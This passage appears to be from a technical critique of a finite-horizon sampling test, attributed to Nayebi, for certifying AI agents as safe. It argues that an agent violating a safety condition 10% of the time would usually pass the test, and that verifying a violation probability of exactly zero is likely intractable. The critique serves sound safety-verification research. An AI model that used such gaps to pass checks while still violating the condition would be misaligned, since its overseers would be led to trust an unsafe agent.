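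Nayebi's finite-horizon method uses sampling instead. It runs the agent repeatedly for a fixed number of steps, adds noise to the results to protect private data, and declares the agent safe if the estimated violation rate is below one quarter. With enough runs, the method quickly distinguishes an agent that never violates the condition from one that does so at least half the time. Nayebi presents it as a test of whether the probability of a violation is exactly zero, but an agent that violates the condition 10% of the time would usually pass.

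There is probably no fast general way to test whether the probability of a violation is exactly zero, even for a single step. Suppose an agent sets 100 switches at random and violates the condition only if the settings satisfy a logical formula. If exactly one combination satisfies it, the probability of a violation is about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and sampling would almost certainly miss it. Deciding whether the probability is exactly zero means deciding whether any combination satisfies the formula, and most computer scientists believe no fast method can do this for every formula.
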